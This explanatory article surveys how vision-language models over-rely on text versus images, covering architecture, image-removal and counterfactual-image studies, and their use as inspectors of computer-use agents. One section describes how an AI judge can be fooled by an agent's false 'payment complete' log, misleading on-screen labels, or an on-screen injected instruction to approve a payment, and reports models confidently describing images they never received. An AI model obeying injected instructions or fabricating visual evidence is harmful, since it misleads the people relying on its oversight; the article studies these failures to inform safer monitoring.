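# When vision-language models believe text over images, and what this means for using them as inspectors

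## How these models combine images and text

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can give it a holiday photograph and ask about the building in the background, or a scanned invoice and ask for the total. This ability also makes these models attractive as inspectors. For example, a company that lets an AI agent pay its bills might use one to look at the screenshots afterwards and decide whether the agent did the job, because it would be cheaper than having a person do it.

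A model's answer about an image may come from what the model learned in training, from accompanying text, or from words visible in the image, rather than from what the image shows. Text dominance is the tendency to answer from text when the image supports a different answer. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, call one form of it "blind faith in text". Text dominance is a particular problem in inspections, because the inspected party supplies much of the text that accompanies the evidence.

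### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the answer. Qwen3-VL, an open model family, has this design (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The usual encoder is a Vision Transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to images with as few changes as possible. The method cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. A learned matrix turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Layers of self-attention then update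 every patch vector with information from all the others. For example, the vector for a patch of plain red pixels can then encode that the patch is part of a warning banner.

According to Anthropic, its Claude models divide images into patches of 28 × 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1,400 × 840 pixels becomes 1,500 patches (50 × 30). A two-word error message in ordinary type might cover five of them. Small print also needs high resolution. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on images of 224 × 224 pixels, then doubled the side length for the last round of training because reading text and charts depends on fine detail.

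The connecting network can be very simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an early model called LLaVA in which a single learned matrix W does the whole job:

H = W · Z

Here Z stands for the encoder's output, and H for vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network instead, which also merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, the results simply join the language model's input alongside the vectors for ordinary tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

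The language model therefore works on one long sequence that holds the picture, the question and any other text. It produces the answer one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer x₁ … x_L is a product:

p(answer | image, text) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, text, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Nothing in this expression gives the image priority over the text. The model learns how much weight to give each during training, and the training loss is computed on words. Liu and colleagues scored LLaVA only on how well it predicted the answers. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) also apply the loss only to text tokens, and they note that visual tokens then receive a learning signal only when text tokens attend to them. When the wording of a question makes the answer easy to guess, a model can score well in training with little use of the image.

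The training text can be generated without using the images themselves. To make LLaVA's 158,000 instruction examples, Liu and colleagues had text-only versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 write questions and answers from captions and lists of object positions.

Designs vary more than they did in 2023. Most models still start from a separately trained encoder, according to Brown and colleagues. Kimi K3, however, trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some recent models have no encoder and feed image patches directly into the network. In all of these designs, the same network processes the image and the text, so the question of which one determines the answer still applies.

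### Contrastive training, and how encoders learn to read

Many encoders owe their abilities to contrastive training, which teaches a network to match images with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both output vectors of the same length. During training, the system takes a large batch of pairs and computes a similarity score s_ij between every image i and every caption j. For each image it then minimizes

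loss_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ii is the score of the true pair and τ is a scaling constant. The loss shrinks as the true caption's score rises above the rest. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's own introduction to the model, the task was to pick the right text out of 32,768 candidates.

After enough training, pictures and sentences about the same thing have similar vectors. A user can then sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs without training the model further, by comparing each photograph's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closer phrase.

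The encoder learns to read as a by-product of learning to match images with captions. Web pictures are full of shop signs, packaging and book covers, and captions often repeat the words on them, so an encoder that can read those words will match more pairs correctly. OpenAI notes that this ability does not appear in standard models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with object labels. The training objective does not require the encoder to distinguish an object from its written name. This helps explain the weakness to written labels that *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) aims to repair.

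Developers now deliberately train models to read text in images. Qwen3-VL's developers started with SigLIP 2, a later encoder in the CLIP style. They then added to the training data 30 million text-reading samples of their own, roughly 30 million synthetic samples covering 29 more languages, and about 7 million documents.

### Four ways for text to displace the scene

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier through a web form. The last screenshot shows the form with an error banner because the bank has declined the card. Beside the screenshot is the agent's log, which ends with the line "payment complete". A second model, the judge, has to decide from images whether the agent did the task. The correct answer is no, but text can lead the judge to answer yes in four different ways.

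Without the log, the judge still has a question about a payment and a picture of a checkout page with every field filled in. In most text about filled-in checkout pages, the payment succeeds. If the judge answers yes for that reason, the cause is the language prior, which is what a model expects to be true from its training and the wording of the question, before it uses the image. The wording can contribute a lot to the error. For example, "At what time did the payment go through?" assumes that the payment went through, which is what the judge should be checking.

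Accompanying text is any writing that arrives with the image, such as a caption, a log or an agent's report. A judge that says a payment succeeded because the log ends in "payment complete" has accepted the log's claim without checking it against the image. Deng and colleagues test for this reliance on text by treating the image, the text and the question as three separate inputs. They collect the model's answer from the image alone, from the text alone and from both together. When the two single-source answers differ, the combined answer indicates which source the model followed. In one of their tasks, which resembles an inspection, the model receives a web page's screenshot and code and has to name the brand, and the code may point to a different brand from the one on screen. Following the text can be reasonable, since a screenshot can be out of date.

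Words inside an image can mislead a model even when there is no log. Many checkout pages have a progress bar that names the stages of a purchase. Here the final stage is labelled "payment complete", but it is still grey because the purchase hasn't reached it. A judge that takes the label as a description of what happened will wrongly conclude that the payment went through, even though it read the words correctly. This label isn't meant to deceive. When someone deliberately puts misleading words in an image so that a model misidentifies what it shows, researchers call it a typographic attack.

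Text on a screen can also contain instructions. For example, the page might include a sentence, from neither the user nor the company running the judge, that tells any AI system reading it to approve the payment. If the judge complies, this is visual prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction in an image or on a screen that its user never gave. Better vision would not necessarily prevent this, because the judge may have processed the error banner correctly and still approved the payment by following an instruction it should have ignored.

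All four routes lead to the same wrong answer, so one wrong verdict isn't enough to identify the cause. The routes also overlap in practice. For example, if the agent's log is open in a window on the desktop, the line "payment complete" becomes text in the image. Experimenters separate the routes by changing one input and holding the others fixed.

### Image-based oversight and the need to read

Image-based oversight means using a model to check screenshots, documents or camera footage for errors, misconduct or danger. The screenshots come mainly from computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A model checking documents may have to judge whether a receipt supports an expense claim or whether somebody has altered a form. A model checking footage often has to judge whether an action took place. This is hard when someone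 starts an action but doesn't finish it, because in most frames a person who lifts a mug without drinking looks much like a person who drinks.

A judge that ignored all text would avoid most of the problems above, but it would be nearly useless because much of the evidence it needs is text. In the payment example, the error banner that shows the failure is text, and an invoice is almost entirely text. Video footage contains fewer words, but a hazard label or a door sign may determine the correct judgment. Some models also receive a video's timing as text. Qwen3-VL, for example, receives a written timestamp before each group of frames. The judge also needs a written task description to check whether the agent paid the right supplier the right amount.

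A good judge therefore has to treat different pieces of text differently rather than ignore them all. It has to use the banner as evidence, check the log against the screen, recognize the progress bar as an ordinary part of the page, and refuse the instruction that didn't come from its user. A model could do one of these and fail at another.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose an agent attempts 200 payments, 160 succeed, and a judge looks at the final screenshot of each attempt. The counts below are invented.

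| What really happened | Judge passes it | Judge rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment went through | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Payment failed | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of real failures that the judge passes as successes, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of real successes that it rejects, here 8 out of 160, or 5%. The judge is right in 182 of 200 cases (91%), even though it passes a quarter of the failures. A judge that passed everything would still be right 80% of the time, with a false acceptance rate of 100%.

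A user may care more about the share of approved payments that failed, which is 10 out of 162 here, or about 6%. This share depends on how often the agent fails. If the agent failed half the time and the judge kept the same two error rates, the judge would pass 25 failures and 95 successes, and about 21% of its approvals would be wrong. A judge's approvals are therefore likely to be wrong more often when it is moved from a reliable agent to an unreliable one.

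Agents tend to claim success in their logs and reports, so a judge that relies on these will mostly err by accepting tasks that failed. It can also reject tasks that succeeded, for instance when the screen confirms a payment but the log records an error that the agent later fixed.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied text dominance in several ways. Asking the same questions without the image shows how well a model can answer from its language prior alone. Images that contradict common knowledge, such as an animal with the wrong number of legs, test whether the model answers from the picture or from what is usually true. To test the effect of other text, experimenters pair an image with a passage that contradicts it, or put misleading words in the image itself. These tests are good at isolating a cause because the experimenter controls the inputs and knows the right answer, but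 their material is often artificial. Measurements inside the networks help determine whether the visual detail never reached the language model or arrived and went unused, which the model's answers alone cannot show.

Other studies are closer to real inspection work. Some measure how often computer-use agents follow instructions that appear on screen. Others compare a model's verdicts on screenshots with what actually happened on the computer to find how often it wrongly accepts a result. Adding written claims beside the screenshots shows how much those claims change the verdicts. Studies of real screens, documents and footage can show whether the failures found in controlled tests also occur in material that wasn't designed to cause them. Trials of remedies test whether changing the training, the instructions or the set-up reduces the errors, and how much useful reading is lost as a result.

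## Tests that take the image away

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on an image is to change the image, keep the question and see whether the answer changes. Experimenters remove the image, replace it with a blank or random noise, hide part of it, or swap it for another picture. A model judging whether a payment went through might get no screenshot, a black rectangle, a screenshot with the error banner covered, or a screenshot of a different payment. If it answers yes every time, it isn't using the screenshot to decide.

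The method predates today's models. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues found that models trained on a popular dataset could often answer correctly from the question alone. They built a new version of the dataset around complementary pairs of images, which made a yes-or-no guess less likely to be correct. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues made the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. Models that had memorized the usual answers did badly on the new test.

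### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how leading models respond to questions about images that aren't there. They wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without images. The set, called Phantom-0, covers subjects from brain scans to license plates and floor plans. One question reads "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The right response is to point out that there is no X-ray. They call it a mirage when a model instead describes the missing image without expressing any doubt.

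GPT-5 checked each reply for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies with neither. It averaged more than 60% across the models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The grading rule is broad, however, because it counts a short answer without a hedge as a mirage, the same as a long false description.

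The wording around the question strongly affected the mirage rate. When the prompt told the model to base its statements on the visual evidence, as many evaluations do, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Rates were lower in the companies' own chat apps than through their APIs, but most of this difference disappeared when a line was added saying that the message had one attachment. An automated inspector would normally run through an API, with fixed instructions that mention a screenshot.

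In a later experiment with a stricter grader, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gave ten open models a black image, a real image of the right kind that belonged to another question, or an image from an unrelated field. The grader had a caption of the image the model received, so it did not penalize a model for describing the wrong image accurately. Before any extra training, the models answered between 45% and 88% of these inputs as if the evidence were valid.

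### How much accuracy survives

A model can also get the right answer without the image. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They ran each benchmark with and without its images and calculated

mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 university-level questions in MMMU-Pro without images, or 47.9%. With images it scored 76.0%, so its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is 47.9 ÷ 76.0, or about 63%. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

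Part of the mirage score comes from chance. The MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing without the images would score 25% and give GPT-5.1 a mirage score of 33%. If we subtract 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's results, the ratio falls from 63% to 45%. The effect is larger for yes/no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. A model that scored 80% with images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 63%. Even so, GPT-5.1 answered many more MMMU-Pro questions correctly from the text alone than guessing would explain.

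Asadi and colleagues then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and no vision encoder on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it couldn't see the X-rays, its success came entirely from patterns in the questions and answer options. It had also been trained on questions from the same source, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. The result is therefore strong evidence against the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether a machine can diagnose a patient without an X-ray.

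Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without saying so. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, and on MMMU-Pro it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. This is a problem for benchmark designers, who often ask a model to guess to find and remove questions that don't need the image. However, the comparison covers only one model, and the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the answers.

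### The same models on different questions

Blind accuracy varies widely between benchmarks, even when the models stay the same. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran eight open models on nine benchmarks and measured the share of accuracy lost when the image was removed. The mirage score is the share that remained. Five of the benchmarks appear below, with accuracies averaged over the eight models.

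| Benchmark | Task | With image | Without image | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | Describe a marked region of a photograph | 73.5% | 1.6% | 2% |
| CountBench | Count objects | 78.6% | 9.5% | 12% |
| InfoVQA | Read an infographic | 66.0% | 16.9% | 26% |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about simple shapes | 88.8% | 38.2% | 43% |
| MMMU | Solve university-level problems | 46.5% | 42.7% | 92% |

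The models' high mirage scores on MMMU and very low scores on RefCOCO are more simply explained by differences between the questions than by models ignoring images on one benchmark and depending on them almost completely on the other. An accounting problem may contain most of what is needed to solve it, but nobody can describe a marked region without seeing it. The models still differ somewhat. On MMMU, all three InternVL3.5 models did better without the image, with the smallest rising from 27% to about 35%, while the three Qwen3-VL models lost about a fifth of their accuracy.

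Singla and colleagues tried to write questions that can't be answered without the image. They collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Three started from the original question or simpler sub-questions, and the fourth from the image alone. Without the images, six open models answered just 1% to 9% of the new questions correctly. Even on the original questions, removing the images cut their accuracy from 40–69% to 5–9%. Singla and colleagues didn't run the closed models without images because of the cost, so their data don't show whether those stronger models would guess better.

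Accuracy with the image also depended on how the questions were phrased. Phi-4 Multimodal correctly answered 49.8% of the original questions but only 10.0% of those written from the image alone. The new questions lacked textual clues, but they were also harder, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing clues alone. They were also less reliable, since human reviewers had to correct 43% of the proposed answers.

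Newer models can also fail almost completely without the images when the questions contain few clues to the answers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, wrote 522 questions about things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, a mirage score of 12%. Most of its correct answers without them were on questions with two possible answers, where it chose one and made up visual details to support it. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how often it noticed that the image was missing, so we can't tell from their result whether mirages have become rarer since Asadi and colleagues' tests.

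### Whether blind accuracy means the model ignores images

A high score without images shows that the answers can be guessed from the questions alone, but not that the model ignores images when it has them. For example, a model may say that a banana is yellow when it has no picture, and still say "green" when it is shown a picture of a green one.

Ahmed and colleagues explain why training leaves both possibilities open. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The lowest training loss that a model can reach while ignoring the image exceeds the lowest loss for a model that uses it by

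I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H measures uncertainty, so the difference is how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. It is close to zero when the question gives the answer away, so such questions do little to teach a model to use the image. The training data also contain no missing or mismatched images. The model therefore never learns how to handle them, and its behavior in tests that use them is weak evidence of how it behaves normally.

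Asadi and colleagues' own data show that models do use images. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428. With images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%, though neither had answered any of them correctly from the text alone. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, the same procedure left 240 questions, and the three models scored only 15% to 23% with images, about what random guessing among five options would give. That comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the procedure keeps the questions on which the text leads them to a wrong answer.

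The output alone can't reveal whether an answer relied on an image that was present, so researchers have to infer it by comparing conditions, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes before turning to the models' internal states. Swapping the image is usually more informative than removing it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In one condition the new patient had the same answer as the original, and in the other the opposite answer. They then calculated

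swap premium = share of correct answers that change when the truth changes − share that change when it doesn't

A model that ignores the image has a premium of zero, whatever answer it tends to give. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the truth changed and 25.7% when it didn't, so its premium was 22.7 points. It was clearly using the X-ray, even though it kept 64% of its correct answers when there was no X-ray. Gemma-4-26B and MedGemma-1.5-4B had premiums of about 30 points. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, so its premium was zero, yet its overall accuracy was 47.9%. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both conditions, which means its answers depended on the image but didn't track the finding.

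The experiment also shows how removing images can mislead: a model's accuracy without them on yes/no questions depends heavily on whether its default answer is the more common correct answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that used images said no every time they gave an answer. Their accuracy therefore equaled the share of the questions they answered whose correct answer was no. A text-only model that tended to answer yes scored 91.8% on a group of questions in which every finding was present, and 46.4% on a group with a nearly even mix.

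The models use the image, but they are still far from using it well. The three models kept about half of their correct answers after the swap made those answers wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems in the audit scored between 50% and 73%. The swaps also have a weakness: two patients' X-rays differ in many ways, so a model might respond to a tube or the patient's position rather than to the disease.

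### Hiding only the part that matters

An inspector often has to notice something small, like an error banner, so it matters whether a model uses the relevant detail or only the general scene. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models, mainly with questions about whether a particular object appears in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 96% of the time with the full image and 50% without it, which is no better than chance. With three quarters of the image blacked out, it was still right 81% of the time, so a rough impression of the image was often enough.

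Lan and colleagues then took photographs that did contain the object and covered only that object. When they blacked out its exact shape, Qwen3-VL-32B still said it was there 90% of the time, down from 96%. When they put a black box over the whole area, it said so 74% of the time. A person might give the same answers, because a glove-shaped hole on a baseball player's hand is good evidence of a glove. When an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of the pictures, which is harder to defend.

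Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option beside yes and no. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. Two models chose it for about 80% of images that were mostly noise, so they could recognize a badly damaged image even though they failed to recognize when the image was missing.

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes less sure of it. To capture this, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compared the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token before and after blurring the part of the image that the question asks about:

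VSI = KL( p(next token | image, question) ‖ p(next token | blurred image, question) )

Zhang blurred the region of each image relevant to the question and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changed. A value of zero means the blur made no difference. Across six open models and three benchmarks, the divergence was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of questions. The highest percentages come from a benchmark with many charts and diagrams, where blurring a single region is less informative. Blurring the whole image had a much bigger effect. In a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% stayed below 0.05, compared with about 42% when Zhang blurred just the relevant region. The models were responding to the image as a whole, but often not to the part that should have determined the answer.

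The models tended to ignore the detail on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. A second judge from a different company would therefore probably miss some of the same details.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study that blurs images step by step, notes that an answer that stays the same after blurring can still be justified if enough evidence remains. In Zhang's data, Qwen3-VL-8B made more errors on the fifth of questions where it was least sensitive than on the fifth where it was most sensitive on one benchmark (10.5% against none), but fewer on another (15% against 25%). Human readers also kept most of their correct answers in a study by Lotfinia and colleagues. When a black rectangle covered the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence, one of the two readers changed 38% of previously correct answers and the other changed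 13%. The three multimodal models that used the images changed 21% to 28%.

The models' confidence did not help identify which answers depended on the evidence. In the same audit, Qwen3-VL-32B's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the rectangle covered the marked area, and 94% for correct answers that didn't. A company that trusted only its judge's most confident verdicts could favor the ones that depend least on the relevant detail.

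### When an inspector's screenshot doesn't arrive

An image can go missing when an upload fails or a program forwards a message's text without its attachment. If this happened to the judge in the payment example, it would still have the task description and the agent's log, which ends in "payment complete". Phantom-0 suggests that the judge may well describe a confirmation page it never received and approve the payment. Anyone reading the verdict would see a plausible description and have no reason to suspect a problem.

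The direction of the error depends on the model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-rays, Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about a finding, which is what an inspector should do. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 30% of these questions, and Mistral-Small-4-119B answered no to nearly all of them. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of absent medical image. Across the five, it named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result. A judge that tends to report problems would reject good work, while one that tends to report success would approve failures. None of these experiments used screenshots from computer-use agents, so we don't know which error is more likely there.

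Even a few lost images could raise a judge's false acceptance rate. The judge in the earlier invented example passed 10 of 40 failed payments, or 25%. If four of those 40 screenshots had never arrived, the judge might have approved all four payments while still passing a quarter of the other 36. It would then have passed 13 of the 40, or 32.5%, even though it read screenshots just as well as before.

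Ordinary software can confirm that an image file is attached before the judge sees the request. A stale screenshot is harder to catch, and Ahmed and colleagues name it as a particular danger because the response looks the same as one based on the right image. For example, a screenshot of yesterday's successful payment to the same supplier is a real image of the right kind. To reject it, the judge has to compare the date, amount and reference number on the screen with those of the payment it is meant to check.

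## Tests with images that contradict common knowledge

Experimenters can also show a clear image that contradicts what a model would guess if the image were removed. They take something familiar, change one fact about it and ask about that fact. For example, they show a rabbit with four ears and ask how many ears it has. A model will answer four if it counts the ears and two if it relies on what it learned in training.

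The question is neutral and no misleading text comes with the image, so an answer of two suggests that the model relied on its language prior, while an answer of three would suggest poor counting. Experimenters therefore record how many answers are wrong and how many of those match the usual fact. They also ask about an ordinary rabbit, because a wrong answer there would suggest a problem other than the language prior.

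### Five-legged animals and four-striped shoes

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built 1,392 test images in seven domains: animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids of shapes. They gave dogs a fifth leg and birds a third, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed or replaced single chess pieces. They made the animals and logos with image generators, had people check them, and drew the rest with code.

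Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about a smaller set of unaltered images. On the altered test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what is normally true of the subject. Their accuracy was lowest on animals, at 2.12%. When Vo and colleagues asked yes/no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal had four legs, the models were right only 25% of the time.

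Some of these errors have other causes. The models scored 0.44% on car logos and 17.57% on shoe logos, probably because car logos take up less of the picture. In the grids, one cell broke the pattern formed by its neighbors, and the models often gave the number that would have fitted it. That expectation came from the image, not from training. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes were hard to spot quickly.

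### Pairs of images that differ in one count

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. The researchers generated 554 pairs of images, of subjects from insects to cottages, and checked every pair by hand. The two images in a pair have the same background, lighting and viewpoint, and differ only in the number of one part. Most of the counts are small, because models are known to count large numbers badly.

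Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because each uses the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a short trial that included altered images. Even so, they show that the altered parts were easy to see.

These models chose the usual count in 77% of their errors. Each question offered the true count, the usual count and two other options, so a model that picked wrong options at random would have chosen the usual count in a third of its errors.

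The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When a part had been removed, they gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added. This matters for inspection, where the fault is often that something is missing.

The pairs also show that models can do well on ordinary images even if they count poorly. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy didn't decline as the count rose, because a model can give the right number of legs for a spider without counting them.

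### What triggers the usual answer

The word "rabbit" in the question might be enough to prompt the answer "two". Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by replacing specific names with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", and accuracy barely changed. The models evidently used the image, but only to identify its subject.

Models made fewer errors when the subject was harder to recognize. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their images, average accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched common knowledge fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Removing the background also makes the relevant part easier to find, so weaker recognition may not explain the whole gain. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. However, a sharp leg or feather can still reveal the animal.

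If models recognize the subject but don't examine its details, an enlarged view of the relevant part should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a set that included everyday manufactured objects and brain scans. A crop of the altered area raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points, and a panel with a magnified view raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8. For the six open models, the better of the two views changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +0.5 points. These results are a less clean test of the language prior because the prompts mentioned the usual fact before the question.

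Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then fell as they used still more. This is a correlation, and models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest. The share of answers matching the usual fact kept falling, so models seem to have made other errors instead when they reasoned longest. In CounterCount, turning on the reasoning mode of four open models raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points.

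### Failing to see and failing to use what is seen

A model that reports two ears on a four-eared rabbit may have missed the extra ears, or it may have detected them and still given the usual answer. Higher-resolution images might fix the first problem but not the second. To distinguish them, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, asked three open models each question eight times, with random variation between the answers. They argue that if some of the eight answers are correct, the model had access to the evidence.

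They measured how firmly a model holds to the usual answer with

prior-lock@k = average over images of [ C(p, k) / C(n, k) ]

where n is the number of answers sampled for each image, here eight, and p is how many of them match the usual fact. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The ratio is therefore the probability that k answers drawn from the eight all match the usual fact.

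One of their images shows a chair floating above a rug. About seven in eight answers placed the chair on the floor. For this image, prior-lock@1 is 7/8, or 87.5%. With four answers it is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or 50%, and with all eight it is zero, because one answer did not place the chair on the floor. The table adds three invented images to show how the average behaves.

| Image | Usual answers out of 8 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
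|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating chair | 7 | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |
| Invented image A | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented image B | 4 | 50% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Invented image C | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 59.4% | 37.9% | 25% |

Only image A remains locked at k = 8, so asking again would never reveal the error. Repeated answers about the chair would eventually differ.

For the three real models, prior-lock fell by 14 to 18 points between k = 1 and k = 8. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, rose by 15 to 22 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models had the correct evidence and that the language prior suppressed it.

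The sampling results alone don't establish this, because an occasional correct answer could be luck. The questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would be right at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). The wording of some correct answers is better evidence. For example, one answer about the chair included the detail that its legs touched neither the rug nor the floor.

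Their training experiment makes a stronger case. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on written descriptions of unusual scenes, without any images, and left its vision encoder and connecting network unchanged. Its average accuracy on three sets of unusual images rose from 66.8% to 80.4%. The language model received the same visual input as before, so it must have used that input better. Its accuracy on ordinary images changed by no more than 0.3 points, so it hadn't just learned to prefer strange answers. Studies that look for the visual evidence inside the networks test this conclusion more directly.

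The wrong answers often came with convincing explanations, much like the descriptions of absent images in Asadi and colleagues' tests. In one explanation, the model described the floating chair as resting on its legs on the rug.

### Unusual scenes that can really occur

Five-legged dogs are so strange that results for them might not apply to anything an inspector would see. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 4,500 image questions around scenes that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon. They used photographs from the web where they could find any and generated the other images.

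They also dropped the assumption that all models expect the same things. When they compared six models' answers without images, agreement between models was below 80%. They therefore ask each model every question without the image first, and treat that answer as the model's own expectation. Questions that it gets right without the image are left out of its score. What remains gives the prior adherence rate:

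PAR = questions on which the model keeps its wrong answer after seeing the image ÷ questions it answered wrongly without the image

Accuracy on the same questions is called filtered accuracy. A third measure, visual information gain, captures changes in confidence that may be too small to change the answer. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

VIG = ln [ p_V / (1 − p_V) ] − ln [ p_B / (1 − p_B) ]

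where p_B is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without the image and p_V is the probability with it. If the image raises this probability from 5% to 80%, the gain is 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33. If it raises it only from 5% to 20%, the gain is 1.56, although the model may still answer wrongly.

GPT-5.5 had a filtered accuracy of 69.9% and repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image on 26.0% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.9% and 30.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash 68.0% and 28.6%. These repeated answers made up nearly nine in ten errors for all three models. Instructing Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step made it worse, raising its adherence rate from 42.7% to 47.7%.

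In Ma and colleagues' overall results, the largest model in each of the six open model families they tested is better at resisting its expectations than the smallest. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, for example, the adherence rate falls from 63.2% for the smallest model to 37.0% for the largest, and the drop is also large in the other five families. Ma and colleagues say that larger models are no better at this, but that is true only for some categories of question.

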